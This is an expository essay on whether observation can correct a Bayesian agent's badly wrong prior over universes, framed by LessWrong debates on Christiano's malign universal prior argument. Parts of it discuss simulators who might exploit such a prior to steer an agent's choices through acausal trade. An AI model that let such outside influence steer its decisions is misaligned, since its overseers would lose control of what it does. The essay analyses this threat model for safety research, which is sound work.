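# Whether evidence can rescue an agent with a badly wrong prior, and how others can exploit the error

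## The question, and the probability it needs

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to a set of hypotheses before it makes some observations, and updates it to a posterior, the probabilities it gives them after taking those observations into account. Probability theory determines how to update but not which prior to start with, so an agent can carry out every update correctly and still hold bad beliefs because its prior was bad. How far observation can make up for a bad prior is an old question in statistics and the philosophy of science. It becomes harder when the hypotheses are whole universes, since some of these may be identical in everything the agent will ever see, and harder again when other agents know of the error and can act on it.

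The question came up in this form in April 2025, in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, decision theory and AI. A commenter claimed that if an agent's prior gives too much weight to some universe, any civilisation in that universe could easily cheat the agent. Wyeth answered that experience should correct a prior that is wrong about which universe the agent is in, at least if the agent chooses its acts by their causal effects. The commenter disagreed, arguing that if the prior were wrong by a few orders of magnitude, even a great many observations would not save the agent.

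The exchange followed almost a decade of argument about one prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post by a doubter, traces the argument to a 2016 blog post in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the "universal prior" may be malign. Roughly, he worried that this prior gives substantial weight to universes whose inhabitants run simulations to influence whoever relies on it. Mark Xu developed the argument and added examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index page for the topic, also lists a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner, who grants in the title that the prior is malign but adds that it is not a big deal. Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, had been a sceptic. In his post, he concedes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses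 that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

The commenter's claim was broader than Christiano's because it covered any prior that is wrong enough, whatever its source. An agent therefore could not escape the problem just by replacing the universal prior with another. Judging the claim requires a way to measure how wrong a prior is and compare that error with the evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds

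Odds compare two hypotheses directly. An agent that gives hypothesis A a probability of 75% and hypothesis B a probability of 25% has odds of 3 to 1 on A against B. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable A makes the observation than B does.

Suppose someone draws a coin from a box in which half the coins are fair and half have heads on both sides. Before any tosses, the right odds that the coin is two-headed are 1 to 1. An agent that instead starts at 1 to 1,000 is off by an error factor, k, of 1,000. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, because heads is certain with a two-headed coin and has a probability of one half with a fair one. After ten heads, the ratios multiply to 1,024, and the agent's odds are 1,024 to 1,000, slightly better than even. An agent that started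 with the right odds would be at 1,024 to 1. A single tail would have a likelihood ratio of zero and would rule out the two-headed coin for both agents. If nobody sees how a toss lands, and this is equally likely with either coin, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Counting factors of two is often easier than multiplying odds. Each factor of two is one bit, so a factor of 1,000 is 9.97 bits, or about 10. Bits measure both the error in the prior and the strength of the evidence, so the two can be added. The agent with the wrong idea of the box starts about 10 bits below even odds, and each head adds 1 bit, so ten heads bring it back to roughly even odds. If it had started at a million to one against, it would have needed about twenty heads.

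The same 10 bits can change a probability a lot or very little. Raising the odds from 1:1 to 1,000:1 moves a probability from 50% to 99.9%. Another 10 bits move it from 99.9% to 99.9999%, which would affect few decisions. How much an error factor of 1,000 matters therefore depends on the current odds and on what the agent is about to use them for.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

Unlike a hypothesis about a coin, which concerns one object, a hypothesis about a universe has to give a probability for everything the agent observes. This requires three parts, which Wei Dai lists in a reply that Wyeth quotes: the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer to the observer's location in the universe.

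If the laws are deterministic, the first two parts, the laws and the starting conditions, fix the entire history of the universe. But an agent observes only one stream of data at one spot, and a complete account of every particle would still not identify which particles make up the agent's own eyes or cameras. The pointer supplies that information. Wyeth notes that the universal prior allows a stream of data to come from the inside of a star or from a random dust cloud, so it takes extra information to place the sensors on a robot or attach them to a brain.

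Two rival hypotheses may therefore describe exactly the same universe and differ only about where the agent is in it. So "the probability of a universe" is a slightly loose expression, because each probability is assigned to a universe together with a location for the agent.

Dai adds the lengths of three shortest programs: one that specifies the laws, one that specifies the starting conditions given the laws, and one that specifies the pointer given both. For simplicity, he assumes a deterministic universe that does not branch. If the laws involve chance, a hypothesis assigns probabilities to observations instead of predicting them with certainty, and Bayes' rule applies as it does to the coin.

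### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in work of 1964 and 1978, to which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) credits it. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run, and write each hypothesis as a program for it that prints the agent's observations as a string of zeros and ones. A program of L bits has a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. A 20-bit program thus has a weight of 1 in 1,048,576 and a 30-bit program a weight of 1 in 1,073,741,824, so the shorter program weighs 1,024 times as much. The prior probability of a string x is the sum of these weights over all the programs whose output begins with x:

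M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p), over every program p whose output begins with x

No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Short programs contribute most of the sum, so people often describe the prior as a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations.

In an example with numbers far smaller than any real case would have, a universe's laws take 8 bits, its starting conditions 5 and the pointer to the observer 7, so the hypothesis is 20 bits long. If the observer is moved to a spot in the same universe that takes 17 bits to specify, the hypothesis grows to 30 bits and its weight falls by a factor of 1,024, although the physics hasn't changed. Odds depend only on the difference between two lengths, so the result would be the same if the laws and starting conditions took millions of bits. Ten bits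 is also a very small amount of program. A typed character takes 8 bits in the usual encoding of text, so a difference of one character in the description of an entire universe changes its weight by a factor of 256, about a quarter of the error factor of 1,000, and a difference of two characters changes it by well over 1,000.

An agent with this prior learns mostly by elimination. It drops any program whose output departs from what it has observed, and the remaining programs keep the ratios they had at the start. If the 20-bit program and the 30-bit program have both printed everything the agent has observed so far, the odds between them are still 1,024 to 1.

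The definition does not specify which universal computer to use, and a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* recounts the invariance theorems, which show that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant. The constant does not grow with the string, but it need not be small, and 10 bits is enough for an error factor of 1,000. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this dependence on the machine as one of the prior's two well-known problems. The other is that no computer can calculate the prior exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually print the required string and which will run forever without doing so. Both problems have standard replies, and there is disagreement about whether the universal prior contains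 the kind of error the commenter had in mind.

### Acting on the probabilities

A wrong probability does no harm until the agent acts on it. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. In an example from *Decision Theories*, a primer on LessWrong, a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 0 are together worth the same as a guaranteed 5.

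Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value given its present beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe CDT as probably the most popular variant of expected utility maximisation. In the procedure that *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes, the agent takes a model of what causes what, sets its own action in that model to each option in turn, and calculates the payoff.

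An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that scores best under its prior. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible series of observations. The score counts the policy's effects in every universe to which the prior gives weight, including those the agent has since learned it is not in.

CDT and UDT recommend different actions in cases like this one. Suppose there are two universes, Left and Right, each with a prior probability of ½. Someone in Right wants a monument in Left, and building it would lower the agent's utility by 1. This person can predict the agent's choices and will produce something in Right that the agent values at 5, but only if the agent would build the monument on finding itself in Left. The agent sees that it is in Left. Under CDT it does not build, because building lowers its utility and has no causal effect on Right.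 UDT instead compares policies using the prior, so building scores ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2, refusing scores 0, and the agent builds. LessWrong's page on *Acausal Trade* uses that term for bargains in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no means of communicating with or affecting one another.

This is why Wyeth limited his answer to agents that follow CDT. Such an agent's prior affects its choices only through its posterior, so any change that observation makes to the posterior carries over to the choices. The agent that follows UDT still scores its policies using Right's initial probability of one half, even after it has clearly seen that it is in Left.

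### Two questions in one

Wyeth and the commenter were arguing about two questions at once: whether the error goes away as the agent observes more, and whether someone who knows of the error can profit from it while it lasts. Answering the first question does not settle the second.

The coin example shows that an agent can correct its belief and still lose money from the earlier error. Before the first toss, the agent that is wrong about the box gives a two-headed coin a probability of 1 in 1,001. It therefore values a ticket that pays $10 if the coin has two heads at about one cent, and will sell one for two cents. Someone who knows what is in the box would value the ticket at $5. If the coin does have two heads, then after twenty tosses the agent's odds have passed 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. It would now pay up to $9.99 to buy the ticket back, because it owes $10 on a ticket it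 sold for two cents.

A large error can also be harmless. An agent might have the odds between two universes wrong by a factor of 1,000 and never correct them, because the two look alike in every observation it makes. The error does the agent no harm if none of its choices depends on which universe it is in and nobody offers it a trade whose payoff does.

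## What it means for a prior over universes to be wrong

An error factor is the ratio of an agent's odds to the odds it should have had. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of fair and loaded dice, and an agent gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that a die from the factory is fair. An inspector who rolls each of a few hundred dice many times will find that about half are loaded, so the agent is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Nobody can check a prior over universes this way, because the agent has a sample of only one universe, seen from the inside, however long it looks.

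Odds of 1,000 to 1 between two universes can therefore be wrong only by some other standard, and the choice of standard can affect whether the agent is being offered a deal or scammed. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the commenter who disagreed with Wyeth imagined simulators in another universe who run copies of the agent and its observations and reward it for doing what they want. The commenter said the simulators are offering the agent a deal if the universal prior is correct, but scamming it if the prior gives their universe far too much weight, though the offer is the same in both cases.

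### Wrong likelihoods and poor calibration

An agent with the right prior can also end up with odds that are wrong by a factor of 1,000 if its likelihoods are wrong. Suppose it starts with the right odds for the factory, 1 to 1, but believes that a loaded die shows a six two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one-third. Each six then makes its odds that the die is loaded twice as high as they should be, and each other number makes them half as high. Thirty rolls of a loaded die should give about ten sixes and twenty other numbers, which leaves the agent's odds too low by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. It now thinks the die is fair, at odds of about 87 to 1, when the right likelihoods would have led it to think the die is loaded, at about 12 to 1. Thirty more rolls like these would increase the error to a factor of about a million. Wrong likelihoods can keep increasing the error as the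 agent sees more rolls, unlike a wrong prior, which changes the odds by a fixed factor at the start.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, across its whole record, about 10% of the events it rates at 10% happen, about 20% of those it rates at 20% happen, and so on. Poor calibration can come from a bad prior, wrong likelihoods or careless arithmetic. But good calibration doesn't show that a prior over universes is right. If two universes look the same to an agent, its forecasts will be the same whichever one it favours, so it could be perfectly calibrated whatever odds it gives them.

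### How easily a factor of 1,000 arises

A prior over infinitely many universes has to give some of them far more weight than others. Wei Dai, in a discussion under his post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), asks how anyone could give equal weight to infinitely many possible worlds, one for each whole number. Equal weights would add up to zero if each were zero, and to more than 1 if each were positive. Because the weights must add up to 1, at most a million universes can have a weight of one in a million or more. If one universe has a weight of 1 in 1,000, then all but a million of the others have less than a thousandth of its weight, so odds of 1,000 to 1 between two universes are not in themselves a sign of error.

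In the universal prior, changing the programming language can by itself greatly change the odds between two universes. Suppose that in one language the shortest programs for two universes, Left and Right, are both 400 bits long, so the odds between them are even. Another language has no built-in instruction for an operation that Left's laws use, and defining it takes 10 extra bits. Left's shortest program is now 410 bits long while Right's is still 400, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of Right.

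A programming language can be designed to favour any hypothesis. One way is to reserve the one-digit program "0" for the favoured universe and put a "1" in front of every program in an ordinary language. The favoured universe then has a weight of at least one half, while every other program is only one bit longer than before. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, gives the example of a language in which a very short program encodes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Defenders of the universal prior cite the invariance theorems and reply that predictions made in different languages converge given unlimited evidence. Matolcsi answers that he has to decide now, without unlimited evidence, whether to go next door, and that if a friend says there is a 50% chance of Bigfoot, he wants an argument against it.

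Insisting on a simple language still leaves a choice of language, because measuring a language's simplicity means describing it in another language, and the length of the description depends on which one is used. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that a civilisation will probably choose a computer that looks simple under its own laws of physics, and is unsure whether absolute complexity makes much sense. Suppose Left's description is 10 bits shorter than Right's in the language used in Left, and 10 bits longer in the language used in Right. Each civilisation would then consider its own universe simpler, and their odds would differ by a factor of about a million.

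### Four standards of error

A trade makes it easier to compare the possible standards. The agent gives odds of 1,000 to 1 on Right over Left, and a civilisation in Right gives even odds. Both want gardens to exist and value a garden equally in either universe, so they disagree only about how much weight to give each universe. The civilisation offers to plant one garden in Right if the agent plants 100 in Left, giving up 100 it would otherwise have kept for itself there.

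For simplicity, this counts as the agent giving up 100 gardens and the civilisation receiving them. By the agent's odds, its expected gain is (1,000 × 1 − 1 × 100) / 1,001, or about 0.9 of a garden. By even odds, its expected loss is (100 − 1) / 2, or 49.5 gardens, and the civilisation's expected gain is the same. Exploiting an agent means gaining, by the correct odds, from trades it accepts because its own odds are wrong, so whether the civilisation exploits this agent depends on which odds are correct.

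There might be a fact about the universes that settles whether the prior is wrong, such as a chance process that determined which of them exists, or a measure of how real each one is. If the measure gives Left and Right equal weight, the agent is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and really has lost 49.5 gardens, so it is fair to call the trade a scam. In an exchange under *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi finds it plausible that such a measure of "realness" exists and that people might be able to work it out. The commenter he is debating thinks people choose a prior much as they choose their ethics, and can then bargain with others who chose differently. This commenter expects mathematical facts to make some priors much more intuitive than others, so the choice would be only partly arbitrary. Someone else doubts that any coherent measure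 exists in the most general case, and says that without one, both probability and expected utility would fail.

Dai raises a problem even for those who believe in the measure. Before observing anything, an agent has no information about the process that makes some worlds more real than others, so it has no way to decide what the weights should be. The civilisation in Right has the same problem. It could profit from the agent's error by luck, but it couldn't know this without some way to find out the measure.

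Even without such a fact, reason might require one particular prior, the one a perfectly rational agent would have before observing anything. An agent whose odds differed from that prior by a factor of 1,000 would then be wrong by that factor. This too would justify the word "scam", because the agent would be losing gardens through a mistake in its reasoning. Matolcsi finds this standard appealing. He says that assigning a 50% chance to Bigfoot being next door must be wrong in some important way, and isn't just a matter of taste like preferring chocolate to vanilla. But he finds that the problem of choosing a language affects every formal prior he can think of.

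The standard for a reasonable prior may be less precise. It might rule out languages built to favour Bigfoot and allow all the ordinary ones. That would be enough to reject the friend's 50%, but if two ordinary languages can differ by 10 bits, it wouldn't show that a factor of 1,000 is an error. One commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* strongly suspects that all natural choices of machine lead to much the same probabilities for events once the agent has taken its observations into account. The commenter offers no proof, and even if this is true of events, it need not be true of the odds between two universes that look alike.

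An agent's answer can also differ from an ideal prior's without the agent having a bad prior. In another comment there, a sequence has matched the binary digits of pi for 1,000 places, and someone who can't calculate the next digit gives 0 and 1 a 50% chance each. An ideal predictor would be almost certain. If it gave the right digit 99.9%, its odds would differ from the person's by a factor of about 1,000. The commenter still considers 50% a reasonable answer, and the person's only fault may be a lack of computing power.

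A prior can be wrong by the agent's own considered judgement, a standard that requires neither a fact about universes nor a uniquely rational prior. Suppose the agent's programmers picked a language for convenience, and it happens to favour Right by 10 bits. If the agent, on reflection, gives the two universes equal weight, its formal prior differs from its considered view by a factor of 1,024. The garden trade then resembles a contract in which a misplaced decimal point has multiplied the price. It is fair to call the trade a scam if the other party knowingly exploits the error, because the agent loses by its own standard.

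A machine may have no opinion about universes apart from its formal prior, in which case this standard has to rely on the judgement of the people who built it. Their judgement may be too vague to show that the prior is wrong. If they would accept any odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1 to 10,000, then odds of 1,000 to 1 aren't a mistake by this standard.

The remaining standard is another agent's prior. The civilisation in Right can say that the agent is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the agent can say the same about the civilisation. Each expects to gain from the trade by its own odds. If this is the only standard available, "scam" is too strong a word for a trade between parties with different priors.

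### Weights as degrees of caring

Some people think there is no true measure to find because the weights express what an agent values. Dai considers four ways to read them. If only one possible world is real, the weights may be beliefs about which one it is. If some worlds are more real than others, the weights may measure how real each one is. If all of them are real, the weights may be beliefs about which one the agent is in, or they may measure how much the agent cares about each.

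Dai finds all four readings arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but a universal prior contains information about which computer it uses, and it is unclear where that information came from. He considers the answer that evolution built useful information into people's genes, but this only moves the question back to the prior that evolution started from. He leans towards reading a prior as a measure of caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. A later LessWrong thread, *what does probability really mean* (2022), describes this reading as one that many people seem to prefer, though its poster has reservations.

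Expected value calculations give the view some support, because only the product of weight and value affects the choice. One agent might give Right 1,000 times the weight of Left and value gardens equally in both. Another might give them equal weight but value a garden in Right 1,000 times as much as one in Left. Under UDT, both agents will choose the same policies, so nobody could tell from their choices whether either one had an unusual prior or unusual tastes.

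Matolcsi comes to a related conclusion by trying to define probabilities through bets. Money doesn't work well as a stake, since ten dollars paid out during hyperinflation are worth very little. He then tries using experiences as stakes, in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p from a random number generator. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent between the two.

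If two identical chocolates, both forgotten, are worth twice as much as one, the answer is 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, she compares the coin's ½ chance of a chocolate with the generator's chance of at least one, which is ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²). These are equal when p is about 0.382, so her "probability" depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi says that this dependence appears whenever people use such bets to reason about simulations, where it can be much larger. Suppose there is one original of an agent and 1,000 identical simulated copies. The odds that the agent is simulated are 1,000 to 1 if every copy counts separately, and 1 to 1 if the simulated copies together count only once. So what looks like an error by a factor of 1,000 could be a disagreement about how to value copies. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he keeps probabilities for everyday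 questions such as whether it will rain. For questions about simulations, he refuses to give a probability and asks what the bet is or what action someone has to choose. One commenter objects that he has shown only that some well-known frameworks have flaws, and adds that most Bayesians would reject the absurd priors too.

Other critics object to the idea that a prior expresses how much someone cares about each possible world. In a comment on Dai's post, one asks why, if no fact makes a prior wrong, people shouldn't adopt a wishful one in which everything turns out as they want. Dai replies that this isn't the prior people have. He asks whether the critic would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argues, the critic already cares more about simple worlds. The critic calls this a good point but adds that wishing has never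 worked for him, which he takes as evidence about the kind of world he is in.

A commenter on Matolcsi's 2026 post objects that the word "caring" conflates beliefs with values. The commenter expects the sun to rise tomorrow because the norms behind induction seem right, not because worlds with a sunrise matter more. Beliefs and values may be different even if neither has an objective basis. The objection is strong for sunrises, where an agent will find out whether it was right, but weaker when the agent is comparing two universes that it will never be able to tell apart.

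### Whether the charge of exploitation survives

Suppose the agent really cares 1,000 times as much about Right as about Left. When it gives up 100 gardens in Left for one in Right, it gains by its own weights, and no further fact turns the gain into a loss. A collector who pays a low price for a painting its owner dislikes does not cheat the owner, even if the collector knows the owner's tastes perfectly. The civilisation in Right does not cheat the agent either. But if it never plants the garden it promised, it has defrauded the agent whatever the weights are.

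In his 2024 exchange, Matolcsi similarly argues that simulators can manipulate an agent that acts on raw probabilities but not one that acts on expected values, because the second kind ignores a tiny simulation in which little is at stake. He calls it "a fair deal" if the simulators offer the agent something in the outside world. But the agent in the garden example does calculate expected values, and it still loses 49.5 gardens when the loss is measured by even odds. Calculating expected values protects the agent only if the weights it uses are right, or if nothing could make them wrong.

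The agent is still being exploited if its weights misstate what it cares about. One commenter tells Dai that people can make mistakes even about "mere preferences". Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) takes the same position on ethics. He believes there is no objective morality, but that his own values make some ways of reaching moral decisions better than others. Suppose an agent would care equally about Left and Right on reflection, but sells Left cheaply because of a quirk in its programming language. It has then lost 49.5 gardens by its own values.

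The same test shows that an agent can't excuse every bad bet by saying it doesn't care about the worlds where it loses. The agent that sold a $10 ticket on the two-headed coin for two cents could claim that it hardly cares about worlds where the coin has two heads. But it would want its $10 back when it lost, so the claim would be false. With Left and Right, the agent may have to work out what it cares about without ever feeling a loss like that.

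## Errors that evidence removes, and how fast

Wyeth answered the commenter that experience should correct a wrong prior. This is right whenever the competing hypotheses keep predicting clearly different observations. The agent only has to keep updating, and doesn't need to know that its prior is wrong or by how much. The number of observations it needs grows slowly with the size of the error.

### Counting the observations

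Ten heads were enough to correct an error factor of 1,000 about the two-headed coin, but most evidence is weaker. Suppose the coin is either fair or bent, and a bent coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. The right odds are even, but the agent starts at 1 to 1,000 against the coin being bent, and it is in fact bent. Each head multiplies the odds on the truth by 0.6/0.5, which adds 0.263 bits. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, which takes away 0.322 bits. The average gain per toss is

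0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 ≈ 0.029 bits

The agent has to make up 9.97 bits, which takes about 343 tosses. The same calculation works for any pair of hypotheses:

observations needed ≈ log2(k) ÷ average information per observation

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true hypothesis from its rival. The table applies the rule to two-headed and bent coins, a very slightly bent coin, and the loaded die that shows a six one-third of the time.

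| Truth | Rival | Average bits per observation | Observations for k = 1,000 | Observations for k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coin | Fair coin | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Loaded die | Fair die | 0.119 | 84 | 168 |
| Coin with 0.6 chance of heads | Fair coin | 0.029 | 343 | 686 |
| Coin with 0.51 chance of heads | Fair coin | 0.00029 | about 34,500 | about 69,000 |

Making the error in the prior 1,000 times larger only doubles the number of tosses needed. The size of the difference between the hypotheses matters far more. A coin that is ten times closer to fair takes about 100 times as many tosses.

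These figures are averages, and luck can speed up or delay the correction. After 343 tosses of the 0.6 coin, the agent's odds are typically within about 5 bits of even, which means between about 40 to 1 against the truth and 40 to 1 in favour. After 1,000 tosses with average evidence, the odds are about half a million to one in favour of the truth.

The direction of the error matters too. An agent that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a two-headed coin needs only one tail to correct the error, which takes two tosses of a fair coin on average.

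For hypotheses like these, the commenter was wrong to doubt that observation could correct the agent's error. Even if each observation provides on average only a millionth of a bit of evidence about which of two universes the agent is in, ten million observations will overcome a prior that favors the wrong one by a factor of 1,000. A camera can record that many pixels in a few seconds.

### A lifetime limit on the cost

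An agent usually has many hypotheses and makes forecasts while it is still unsure which one is true. A more general result limits how much worse the prior can make those forecasts, as measured by log loss. A forecaster that gave probability p to what actually happened loses log2(1/p) bits, so it loses 1 bit if p was 50%, 10 bits if p was 1/1,024, and nothing if p was 100%.

Let M(x) be the probability that the agent gives to a whole sequence of observations x before seeing any of it. This is the average of the probabilities that its hypotheses give to x, weighted by the prior. One of the hypotheses, μ, is true and has prior weight w. It contributes w·μ(x) to the average and no other hypothesis can contribute less than zero, so for every sequence x

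M(x) ≥ w·μ(x)

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this property dominance and base their convergence results on it. The agent's successive forecasts multiply to M(x), so its losses add up to log2(1/M(x)). A forecaster who knew the truth from the start would lose log2(1/μ(x)). The difference is the agent's excess loss:

excess loss = log2(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ log2(1/w)

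The limit holds for sequences of any length, including unlucky ones. An extra error factor of 1,000 divides w by 1,000, which raises the limit by 9.97 bits over the agent's entire lifetime.

The agent that is wrong about the box of coins gives a two-headed coin a prior probability of 1/1,001. If the coin does have two heads, the agent loses a total of 9.97 bits over an endless run of heads, compared with 1 bit for an agent that started at even odds. About 9 of those 9.97 bits are lost in the first ten tosses. After 20 tosses, the agent's remaining losses total less than 0.002 bits.

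The inequality that bounds log loss also limits the number of wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, gives a short proof for the case where the truth is deterministic. Suppose the agent always guesses the outcome it thinks most likely. Whenever it guesses wrong, it gave the true outcome a probability of at most one half, so M(x) falls by at least half. But M(x) can never fall below w, so the agent can make at most log2(1/w) mistakes. An error factor of 1,000 therefore raises this limit by about ten mistakes.

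If the truth involves chance, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will sometimes guess wrong, so an agent's mistakes are compared with that forecaster's. Leike shows that when there are two possible outcomes and their true probabilities stay at least ε away from one half, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most ln(1/w)/ε, where w is the weight the agent's prior gave the truth. For the 0.6 coin, ε is 0.1, so an agent that gave the truth a weight of 1/1,001 can expect at most about 69 more wrong guesses than someone who knew the coin's bias, however long they both play and whatever else the agent thought possible.

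Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar bound for decisions in general, as long as no single decision can cost more than 1 unit. If L is the agent's total expected loss and L* is that of an agent who knows the truth, then

(√L − √L*)² ≤ 2 ln(1/w)

When w is 1/1,001, the right-hand side is 13.8. If the informed agent would lose nothing, the other agent can expect to lose at most 13.8 units over its lifetime. If even the informed agent would lose 10,000 units to chance, the other agent can expect to lose at most about 757 units more, an increase of less than 8%.

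These limits are often far too pessimistic. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) imagine an agent with the universal prior that repeatedly sees the same patternless 512-by-512-pixel picture. The picture takes about 6.3 million bits to specify, so the standard bound allows for millions of errors, although any reasonable forecaster would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber prove a bound on future errors that depends mainly on how much information about the truth is still missing from the agent's past observations. In this example, the bound falls to a small constant after the first picture. An agent with a long past may therefore have already made most of the errors its prior would cause.

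### What the convergence theorems require

The bounds above assume that the truth has positive weight. Several older theorems give different conditions under which an agent will converge on the truth.

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under certain conditions, an agent's posterior will concentrate ever more closely around the true hypothesis, except possibly for a set of hypotheses to which the prior gave a total probability of zero. As Miller (2018) explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, the observations must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, like tosses of a single coin, and different hypotheses must give different probabilities to what the agent might observe.

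That exception can be enormous. Miller repeats the standard criticism that if the prior puts all its weight on one value, the theorem still applies, but the agent will be wrong forever unless that value is the true one. He replies that a sensible prior makes the exception very small. For a coin of unknown bias, a prior that spreads its weight over every interval of possible biases leaves only a set of biases with zero total length. But Miller grants that the criticism is fair to the extent that the theorem doesn't identify which biases are in that set. When a hypothesis takes infinitely many numbers to describe, as the shape of an unknown curve does, the set where learning fails can be very large even if the prior looks reasonable.

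Lorraine Schwartz gave a stronger condition in 1965, which *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) discusses alongside Doob's. Roughly, the prior has to give positive weight to the hypotheses close to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. Making that weight 1,000 times too small doesn't affect whether the prior meets the condition, because a positive weight divided by 1,000 is still positive.

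David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped the assumption of repeated, independent observations in 1962. Their theorem applies to two forecasters who see the same data, provided the second gives some probability to every event that the first considers possible. The first forecaster then expects with probability 1 that their forecasts will merge, meaning that their largest disagreement about any future event, even one that depends on the whole infinite future, will shrink to zero. If the first forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, the second will learn to forecast correctly. In Leike's example, all ravens are black, and an agent with a suitable prior becomes ever more confident that it will never see a raven of another colour, though it has seen only finitely many.

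Blackwell and Dubins's condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and another is sure it lands heads one-third of the time. Neither rules out any finite series of tosses, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects. They will never agree, however many tosses they watch. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

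*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. If the first forecaster is another agent with a prior, the theorem shows that this agent expects the second to come to agree with it, but does not show whether either will be right.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the universal prior's prediction errors, assuming the observations come from a computable distribution, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate to any accuracy. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the agent's probability and the true one. The expected total error over all time is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution. Some versions of the bound add a constant. Because the total is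 finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. If a different programming language makes that program 10 bits longer, the limit rises by only 6.9.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of universal machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large. Leike concludes that no finite-time guarantee holds for every machine, though even a terrible choice succeeds eventually. The optimist's case is therefore strong for an error of 10 bits but much weaker for one of 10 billion bits.

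### Priors that a computer can run

No computer can calculate the universal prior, so any agent we could build would have to use something else, and the standard proposal is a computable approximation. The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, which defenders usually excuse on the grounds that priors based on different machines converge. Neth argues that these two replies conflict, because the computable approximations need not converge.

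Universal priors for different machines converge because each dominates the other. Neither gives zero probability to anything to which the other gives positive probability, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies in both directions. The problem with approximations comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones that it predicts badly. The sequence starts with 0. Each later digit is 1 if the prior, given the digits so far, assigns a probability below one half to a 1 coming next, and 0 otherwise.

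The prior is computable, so a program can produce this sequence. But after the first digit, the prior gives each correct next digit a probability of at most one half. If it gave the whole sequence a positive weight w, this could happen at most log2(1/w) times, by the same halving argument that limits wrong guesses. It happens infinitely often, so the weight is zero.

Neth gives the example of a computable prior that treats every digit as the toss of a fair coin. Putnam's procedure, applied to this prior, produces an endless string of zeros. After a million zeros, the prior still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being 1. Another computable prior could give this string a positive probability and learn it easily.

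Two approximations to the universal prior can have different blind spots like these, and then they no longer meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give some positive probability to the two polarising, with their largest disagreement growing towards its maximum as both are updated on the same evidence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things would restore convergence. But every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, so this would mean assuming in advance that certain patterns never occur, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

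A referee suggested to Neth that the agent's real prior could be the universal one, with the approximations used only to calculate it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such a prior, but thinks it plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one.

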